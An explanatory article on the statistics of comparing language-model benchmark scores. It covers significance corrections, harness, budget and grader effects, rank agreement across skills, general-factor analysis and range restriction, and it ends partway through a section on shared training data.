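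The choice of correction also affects which gaps count as significant. For Opus and Terra, *p* is 0.0015, which would be clearly significant in a single comparison but misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011 for 45 pairs. It would pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg method that Benchek and colleagues used. Conversely, their three significant gaps below 4 points would all fail under Bonferroni. So the contrast between "34 of 36" and "2 of 21" is partly due to how strict the corrections were and partly due to which models were compared, since the accounting scores range from 24% to 56% and the second count covers only a group of similar models.

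Those three small gaps are also less certain because the significance tests treat all 160 tasks in the accounting benchmark as independent, even though each company's 16 tasks share files. If this clustering raised the standard errors by about a third, none of the three gaps would be significant. The same concern applies to the 600 tasks from Lai and colleagues, which come from 20 basic scenarios.

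With partial credit, the result can also depend on whether researchers test the average gap or the number of tasks won. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' study, Qwen 3.8 Max leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by an average of 1.0 point, with an interval from −2.2 to +3.5. Qwen scores higher on 64 tasks and lower on 32, but DeepSeek tends to win by larger margins. If each model were equally likely to win a task, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand times.

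### Overlapping error bars

Two models can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though people often take overlap to mean a tie. On the accounting benchmark, the 95% intervals are 52.7 to 60.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 49.0 to 56.3 for Muse Spark 1.1. These intervals overlap by 3.6 points, yet the paired difference is significant.

Each error bar includes uncertainty about how hard the tasks are, but much of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the example of 500 questions, error bars of 4.4 points each way stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 8.8 points, but with a correlation of 0.6, a gap of 3.9 points is significant.

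Error bars that leave out data noise can lead to the opposite mistake. Vrdoljak and colleagues also report intervals that cover only the variation between runs, which are 65.4 to 69.2 for Opus 5.5 and 62.2 to 65.2 for Astra. These intervals do not overlap, even though the lead could easily disappear with another 100 tasks. Readers should therefore check which kind of noise error bars include before comparing them.

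### Gaps that are not significant

Two models may differ even when the measured gap between them isn't significant. The interval for the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra includes both zero and a lead of more than 9 points for Opus. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the true gap had to be about 8 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could easily have missed a gap of 5.

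The results from Lai and colleagues show why "not significantly different" can't mean "equal". Claude Opus 5 does not differ significantly from GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra, but Sol and Terra differ significantly from each other. If the first two results meant equality, Sol and Terra would also be equal.

Researchers can check whether a test could have detected a gap large enough to matter. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of why people disagree when they label sentences, does this for each comparison. It draws a conclusion from a significance test only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a size fixed in advance. Otherwise it reports only the estimate and its interval. Showing that two models are close enough to treat as equal requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole plausible range of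 the gap is too small to matter.

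## Can the test setup produce the gap?

More questions reduce the random error in a gap, but they can't remove an advantage that the test setup gives to one model. Suppose *S<sub>A</sub>* is the number of points by which a setup raises or lowers model A's average, and *S<sub>B</sub>* is the same for model B. On a test of *n* questions, the measured gap is

$$\text{gap} = (M_A - M_B) + (S_A - S_B) + e$$

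where *M* is again the model effect and *e* is random error, which shrinks as *n* grows. A setup that helps both models equally cancels out, just as the task effect does. If it helps A by 3 points more than B, the extra 3 points stay in the gap at any *n*, and they can put A ahead on skill after skill.

If A and B are equally good, the false 3-point lead is only 1.5 standard errors on a 500-question test with a standard error of 2.0 points. On 5,000 questions of the same kind, it is 4.7 standard errors, so the larger test makes a wrong conclusion look certain.

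Random error can be just as large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging over more runs reduces that variation but does not correct a biased setup.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows the problem with 4,676 Arena matches. Three language models each judged every match using five differently worded prompts. Messing then computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over all 15 combinations. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

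### The software around the model

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, also called a scaffold. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, returns the results of its actions, and decides when a run ends. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moves GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, another software test, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each of these comparisons involves only one model. To find out whether the harness changes the gap between models, researchers have to run several models in several harnesses.

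*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models and five harnesses. Its 150 tasks ask an agent to sort scattered records, such as meeting notes, into nested folders. Averaged over the models, the harnesses shift scores by −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages span 27.2 points. For seven of the nine models, scores with the best and worst harness differ by at most 2.3 points. The largest difference is 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

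In the published scores, only two of the 36 pairs of models change order from one harness to another. Both pairs are about a point apart on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash by 0.6 points in one harness and trails it by 3.8 in another. Some of the smallest leads may be due to chance, since three identical runs of one system had averages up to 0.4 points apart. On these tasks, then, the choice of harness can change the order of two models with very similar scores, but it can't explain gaps of 5 points or more.

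The test setup can produce the gap on harder tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. One benchmark was a 63-task selection from Terminal-Bench 4, where agents have up to eight hours to solve each hard problem from the command line. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in the OpenHands harness and trailed it by 30.2 points in PI. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could be chance, but the 38-point swing between the two harnesses is about three standard errors, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison.

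Li and colleagues traced some of the differences to how harnesses handle errors. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. Astra suits PI because it sets its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with the content missing. Differences in error handling probably matter less when the task is sorting records into folders.

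A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules in different harnesses. The models' average compliance in each harness was between 87.3% and 92.1%, but qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four in one harness (93.6%) and the least compliant in another (82.1%). The evidence that the models respond differently to the harnesses is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07).

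*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) compares five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The model accounts for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and repeat runs for 18%. The choice of harness can change the gap between two models only through the interaction. On two of the four kinds of task, the harnesses differ mainly in how often the agent delivers an answer. That rate varies by up to 54 percentage points for the same model, but on questions answered in every harness, scores usually vary by only 2 to 6 points.

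Messing estimated the size of the interaction on an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 17 models in six harnesses. A model's score in one harness typically differs by 3.5 points from what its overall strength and the harness's average effect would predict. This adds a typical error of about 5 points to the gap between two models, however many tasks the test has.

### Budgets of tokens and steps

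Evaluators usually limit how much text a model may produce, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), or how many steps an agent may take. Tight limits favour models that reach an answer quickly. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four small and medium-sized models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, LLaMA 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with a limit of 256 tokens. With 4,096, GPT-OSS came first at 94.9% and LLaMA was third or lower.

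An answer cut off by the token limit counts as wrong, so part of a gap between models may reflect answer length rather than reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scores highest on the full set of 500 problems in MATH-500, but Qwen-3 32B scores highest on the problems that all four models finished. That limit is very low by current standards. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) finds the same pattern at higher limits, where models with concise reasoning lose less accuracy as the limit shrinks.

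*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested much larger budgets. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in the same harness, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was correct. An attempt counted as successful if any of its answers was correct.

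| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These gains are changes in score, not rank, but they vary so much from model to model that the gaps must change too. The reported gain on FrontierMath is 11.7 ± 11.0 points. The second number is probably the standard deviation across models, in which case some models gained very little and others gained over 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest of the six, stopped improving earlier than the newer models, so a small budget hides part of the newer models' lead. This evidence rests on only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth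 more than 8 points.

How evaluators divide a token budget also affects the gap, because many short attempts favour older models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The ten short attempts raised the average score on all five benchmarks but tended to help newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

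*COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026) gave four models 70 science and mathematics tasks with a limit of ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13, Grok 4.20 four and GPT-5.4 three. The two stronger models also used more of their turns, averaging 6.5 and 8 steps, while Grok averaged 4.5 and GPT-5.4 averaged 3.8. Waters and colleagues suggest that the extra steps explain part of the gap.

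Their own figures give this explanation little support. Opus solved 21% of the tasks where it made no substantive use of tools, and 23% of those where it installed extra software and took about twice as many steps. GPT-5.4 solved 5% without tools. So the gap is nearly as large when neither model uses tools. Different reasoning settings could also cause the gap, since Opus wrote about 21,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.4 only 2,400.

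The turn limit doesn't explain the gap between the two pairs either. It stopped 26 of Gemini's runs, six of Opus's and four of the other two models' combined. When Waters and colleagues left out runs without a gradable answer, the gap in average score between the pairs grew from 19 to 28 points. But the limit could easily have determined the order of Opus and Gemini, which are two tasks apart.

### Prompts and computers

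For current models, prompt wording usually matters less than the harness. Messing tried four versions of the instructions for MMLU, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. When Epoch AI varied both the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is no more than chance could produce on 198 questions.

A prompt that leaves the answer format unclear can distort scores much more. The fifth version of Messing's MMLU prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers, many of which were cut off by the token limit. Messing excluded this version. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance in average accuracy from 2.7% to 70%. Such a prompt would give a large advantage to a model that happens to answer with just a letter.

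An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The strictest setup stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01). On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

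Tripling the resources cut the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but barely changed the score, because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Adding more resources beyond that raised the score by almost 4 points, as the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software packages and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write the calculation from scratch and succeed.

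Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The warning applies most directly to scores from different laboratories. If two models run on the same machines, extra resources change the gap only if one model benefits from them more than the other, and Anthropic gives no figure for that difference.

The company that runs a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI tested models with downloadable weights through several hosting companies and found that scores varied for every model. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and these problems were worse for a newly released model. A comparison made soon after release may therefore understate a new open model's ability.

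### Graders

An automatic scoring rule can favour the way a particular model writes. SAFI's scoring program rewards length, so a model that writes longer answers gains points on every task. A grader that is itself a language model may give higher scores to certain styles, including its own.

Messing had three language models judge 141 responses on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to measure how much the choice of grader matters. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this analysis and one on political texts, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

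These percentages concern the level of a score more than the gap between models. A strict judge lowers every model's score, and most of that effect cancels out when the models are compared. A judge can distort the gap by being stricter with one model than with another, but Messing's analysis doesn't isolate this effect.

Waters and colleagues looked for such favouritism in their jury of five language models. The jurors split more often over answers from Opus and Gemini, and usually rejected those from GPT-5.4 and Grok unanimously. Waters and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' answers were plainly wrong, but five jurors with the same bias would also be unanimous. Comparing the models on only the 35 tasks graded by exact match would be a better check, because style can't affect the verdict there. One juror was an OpenAI model, so a preference for its own company's style would have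 helped GPT-5.4, which came last.

### What "the same conditions" can mean

Evaluators can give every model identical settings, or give each model the settings in which it does best. The results from Li and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The table gives Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra in points, with negative numbers where Astra is ahead:

| Benchmark | Same harness, lowest to highest of four | Each company's own harness | Each model's best harness |
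|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general computer tasks) | −7.2 to +4.2 | +5.2 | +2.5 |
| ALE-CLI (professional tasks) | −8.2 to −0.7 | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | −30.2 to +7.9 | −6.3 | −3.2 |

With identical settings, only the model changes, but the settings favour whichever model they suit best. Using each company's own harness doesn't guarantee the best settings either. Codex, OpenAI's harness, never gives Astra its highest score, while Claude Code is best for Claude on two of the three benchmarks.

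Testing each model with its best settings gives results closer to what a skilled user could achieve, but it favours models whose developers have spent more effort on tuning. Epoch AI warns that adapting a harness to each model also risks fitting it to the benchmark. And the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, especially for a model that evaluators tried in more harnesses. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and comparing the models on another.

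Even when budgets are identical, the unit affects the comparison. In PI, Astra costs $4.66 per task on Terminal-Bench 4 and Claude costs $20.28, so a limit in dollars would restrict Claude far more than a limit in hours would. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range, which shows where a lead appears or disappears. For a company replacing the model inside an existing agent, the relevant gap is the one in that agent's harness at its usual budget. A company free to choose the whole system should compare each model in its best harness, at a price the company is willing to pay.

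## What does it show when the ranking is the same on every skill?

A model that leads on every skill looks more convincing than one that leads only on average, and luck alone seldom produces the same ranking on every skill. Suppose three models are equally good and chance decides their order on each skill independently. Three models can finish in six different orders. With three skills, the second and third each have a 1 in 6 chance of repeating the first skill's order, so all three agree 1 time in 36. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so they keep the same order over five skills only 1 time in 24<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 330,000.

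### Measuring partial agreement

Most sets of rankings agree only in part. Kendall's *W*, the coefficient of concordance, measures the agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. For *m* models ranked on *s* skills, we add up each model's ranks and see how widely the totals spread:

$$W = \frac{12V}{s^2(m^3 - m)}$$

*V* is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total. When four models keep the same order on all five skills, their rank totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20, so *V* is 125 and *W* is 1.

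In the altered version of the invented table, where D beats A on Skills 2 and 5, the rank totals are 11 for A, 10 for B, 15 for C and 14 for D. *V* falls to 17 and *W* to 0.14. Random orders over five skills give an average *W* of 0.2, so these rankings agree slightly less than we would expect by chance. B has the best rank total, although A has the highest average score.

*W* depends only on the order of the models, so when the ranking is the same on every skill, *W* is 1 whether the leader is ahead by 10 points or by a hundredth of a point.

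### Why the chance calculation overstates the evidence

The figure of 1 in 330,000 assumes five independent skills, but the skills in one test are rarely independent. The same people usually write all the questions in the same format, and the same grader marks the answers. A model that suits that format gains on every skill. If the five skills amount to only two independent ones, the chance that four equal models rank in the same order on every skill is 1 in 24.

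Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many independent signals a benchmark provides. They split the variation between models into separate components and calculate

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the variation in component *i*. This "effective dimensionality" is 1 if a single component holds everything and 5 if five components hold equal shares. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which run from biology to economics, come to about 1.1. The six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard come to 1.7, and two of them, MMLU-Pro and BBH, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

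*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which is equivalent to about 1.1 independent dimensions. Someone who knew the ranking on a few of those tasks could have predicted most of the rest, so a stable ranking across all 23 is much weaker evidence than 23 independent confirmations would be.

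We can't tell from these counts why the scores agree. Shared question formats would lower the counts, but so would real differences in overall strength, especially if the group includes both very weak and very strong models.

People also tend to notice a stable order after seeing the results. Tasks can be grouped by subject, difficulty, length, format or date, and a grouping is more interesting to report when the order happens to hold throughout it. If three equal models have a 1 in 36 chance of keeping their order in any one grouping, someone who looks at 20 independent groupings has a 43% chance of finding at least one where they do. The 1 in 36 figure applies only to a grouping chosen before seeing the results.

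### A consistent difference can be tiny

Even with these caveats, a ranking that holds over many varied skills is good evidence that something consistent separates the models, though it doesn't show that the difference is large. It also means that the same model leads however those skills are weighted.

Whether a ranking is the same on every skill depends on how large the gap between the models is compared with the noise in measuring it. For example, two models might each get about half the questions right on five skills, with scores on individual questions that correlate at 0.5. With 10,000 questions per skill, the standard error of the gap is 0.5 points, so a model with a true lead of one point on every skill would come out ahead on all five 89% of the time. With 100 questions per skill, the standard error is 5 points, and the same model would come out ahead on all five only 7% of the time.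 A stable ranking can therefore come from a long test of models that hardly differ.

A ranking that changes from skill to skill is also weak evidence that the models have different strengths. If one model is better at each of five skills, but its true lead on each is only as large as the standard error, it will still score lower than the other model on at least one skill more often than not.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that the models differ in ability. If three models are equally correct on everything but habitually write 400, 300 and 200 words, a grader that adds a point for every 100 words will rank them in that order on every skill, and *W* will be 1. Adding more skills marked by the same grader would only repeat the result. The stable order on SAFI's three levels of difficulty therefore can't settle which model is better, because one program that rewards length scored all three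 levels.

### The general factor

Language models that score high on one test tend to score high on others. Researchers call the single statistical dimension that captures this pattern a general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Spearman proposed that one underlying variable, *g*, explains the correlation.

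The usual way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. For each benchmark, we subtract the average score over all models, and often also divide by the standard deviation so that every benchmark counts equally. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

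If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

For five benchmarks, the share is 20% with no correlation and 77% with correlations of 0.71.

The analysis subtracts each benchmark's average score, which removes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. In the original invented table, differences between models account for 0.3% of all the variation, but the first component accounts for 100% of the variation *between* models. So the first component can account for 90% of the variation between models even when that variation is a tiny share of the total.

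A large first component is a general factor only if its weights have the same sign on all or nearly all of the benchmarks. In the altered invented table, the first component still accounts for 99% of the variation between models, but its weights are positive on Skills 1, 3 and 4 and negative on Skills 2 and 5. It therefore measures the contrast between A's strengths and D's rather than overall strength.

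### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair, using only benchmarks that share at least five models with each of the others. The median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test, at least over the range of models in these data. Some of the individual correlations are very rough because they are based on only a handful of models.

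This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It uses the curve from item response theory but treats each benchmark as a single question, so each model has one capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks.

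They chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't fully describe a model. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for 71% of the variation on average. The index also accounts for 85% of the variation in a measure that was not part of it, the logarithm of the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The median for single benchmarks is 62%.

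The prediction errors have a pattern, though. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses those differences with principal component analysis. The first component explains about half of the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. The second is much smaller, about as large as random data could produce. Its weights are positive for tests of agents that use computers and software tools, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The author calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models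 and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

The half of the variance outside the first component includes prediction noise and differences in test setup as well as specialization. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks. The analysis filled in the missing scores from similar cases, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

### Predicting one score from others

If a general factor is strong, it should be possible to predict a score that no one has measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the possible scores exist. Where the same models have been tested on the same benchmarks, two factors account for over 90% of the variation. All 133 benchmarks have the same sign on the first factor, which orders the models by general capability. The second separates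 kinds of work, with long documents and coding towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other.

The 90% is less striking than it sounds because the complete blocks of scores are small. One block has 42 models but only four benchmarks, so two components would explain at least half of the variance even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. Another has 13 benchmarks but only six models, whose scores can vary along at most five dimensions.

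Zeng and Papailiopoulos's prediction test is stronger evidence. They hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them with their method, BenchPress. It converts percentages to log-odds, starts from the model's and the benchmark's averages, and adds a correction based on two factors. Using more than two factors made the estimates less accurate. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions were off by more than that.

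They then checked whether the predicted scores put pairs of models in the right order on each benchmark:

| Smallest true gap included | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| any | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 92.1% |

Pairs with large gaps count in every row, which hides how poor the predictions are for small gaps. Judging by the numbers of pairs, the predictions put about 64% of pairs with gaps between 2 and 5 points in the right order, and they were hardly better than chance below 2 points. These figures are rough because the published percentages are medians over benchmarks. BenchPress can distinguish a strong model from a mediocre one without running the test, but it can't replace the test when two models are 2 or 3 points apart.

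A few test results for a new model seem to improve predictions of its other scores a great deal. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier releases and some of each model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the model's own scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with no error.

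The published scores come from different harnesses, prompts and reasoning settings. Some of the 4.6-point error must come from these differences in testing rather than from real differences in what the models do well.

### Agreement is weaker among similar models

A correlation depends on how different the models in the comparison are. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 over all models, and the scores on each have a standard deviation of 20 points. A model's score on the second test then typically differs by 8.7 points from the score predicted from its first. In a group of similar models, whose scores on the first test have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the predictable part of the second score varies by 4.5 points. The unpredictable part still varies by 8.7, so the correlation falls to 0.46.

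Statisticians call this range restriction. If *u* is the group's standard deviation on the first test divided by that of all models, the correlation within the group is

$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Here *r* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.25. If the scores follow bell curves, two models picked at random are in the same order on both tests 86% of the time in the full set, but 65% in the narrow group. The tests and each model's mix of strengths have not changed. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.73, like Epoch AI's median, would fall to about 0.26.

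Epoch AI warns that the correlations it finds between benchmarks depend partly on which models each benchmark includes. The models in METR's test of task length run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart come out in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to rank some of them differently from other benchmarks.

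In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale, where Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 are 1.25 units apart. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the top ten spanned less than five months of progress. A general factor that clearly separates 2023 models from 2025 models may give very little information about the order within such a close group.

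On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first component accounts for 76% of the variation in the six scores of 4,576 models. But Sha and Zhao found that the model with the highest unweighted average ranked 441st on MATH, and that the leader changed in 38% of trials when they weighted the six benchmarks at random. A rank of 441st is still in the top tenth, as we would expect from a general factor, but that factor doesn't help us decide whether the model is the best choice for mathematics.

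The correlation between two skills can change sign depending on which models are compared. Over all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, correlate at about +0.5. In a selected group of 188 models, they correlate at −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models do better on both tests. Once size varies less, the models that are better at one test tend to be worse at the other. The negative correlation may not hold in other groups.

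Direct evidence about small groups of recent models is scarce and noisy. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with four other leaderboards using Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs in the same order on both lists minus the share in opposite order. *τ* is 0.60 for Arena, 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 for BrowseComp, a test of web search. Five models make only ten pairs, so these values mean that 8, 7, 6 and 5 pairs agree. A random order would reach 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time. The figures could reflect real disagreement between the tests or just noise.

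Amin's data show the same difficulty. Coding scores on SWE-bench Verified and science scores on GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.72 across 34 models, but no correlation is detectable among the five released before 2025. The small number of models is a likely reason, because with only five, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Amin instead blames the narrow range of the five models' coding scores, which is less likely because they range over 32 points (16.8 to 49.0), and the later models' range isn't much wider, at 39 points.

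### One ability, or many that improve together?

A general factor can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI's essay calls "deep" and "contingent". If the factor is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability makes a model better at all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once.

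Some AI systems have narrow abilities and others have broad ones. AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else. Early language models learned mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and they outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same under either reading. The essay counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data, which supports the same reading, though such training might carry over to other tasks.

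A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has worked on. Models should rank there much as they do elsewhere if one ability drives performance on everything, but not if developers improve each skill separately. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known examples are a biased sample.

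Another approach is to give all models the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models on practice questions from each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark. The average *τ* between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After this training, the first component accounted for 86% of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no practice questions.

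Much of the disagreement between rankings therefore seems to come from how well each model was prepared for each test. Once preparation is equal, a more general difference between models remains, which fits the deep reading. But the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the strong agreement between rankings may largely show that big models learn more from practice than small ones. Equal preparation might not produce one stable order among a few leading models of similar size.

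Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the dominant factor in Open LLM Leaderboard scores appears to be a stand-in for the number of parameters. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, that factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better. Larger models do answer more questions correctly, but a factor that mostly tracks size is not evidence of a single ability inside the models.

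Release date could also explain the general factor, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer tested this with five well-known benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all of them. The first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend over time could predict, the share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it.

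Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, as developers moved from simply building larger models to different designs and methods of reasoning.

The data are too limited to establish this. With seven models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. The first period also lasted 13 months and the second only six, so a narrower range of ability among the models may have lowered the second figure. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which would have brought scores on some benchmarks closer to the maximum. A second factor was no larger than random data would produce in any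 of Krakauer's seven tests.

The correlations left after removing the first component are about as negative as arithmetic alone would make them, though Krakauer takes them as a further sign that models specialize, trading one skill against another. Seven of the ten are negative, and their average is −0.24. Because the first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to almost zero. A model that scores above the component's prediction on one benchmark must therefore score below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

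Which of the two readings is correct matters most for skills that no one has tested. If a single ability explains the scores, a model that leads on every tested skill will probably lead on a new one too, provided its lead is large enough to outweigh its particular weaknesses. If developers have instead improved each skill separately, leading on all of them is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on a task the developers never had in mind.

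## What do shared training data and similar architecture do to the comparison?

AI companies train their language models on much of the same public text, and nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer. Four models from four companies may therefore differ less than we might expect. If they learned the same things, they will tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, and their average scores will be close. But scores also rise and fall together because some questions are hard for any model, so we need a way to tell these two causes apart.

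### Hard questions and shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Their failures could be related in different ways:

| How the two models fail | Correlation of scores | Agreement when both are wrong | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails on its own random 20 questions | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Both always solve the same 60 and have an even chance on each of the other 40 | 0.38 | 33% | 0.23 |
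| The same, but when both are wrong they always pick the same option | 0.38 | 100% | 0.42 |

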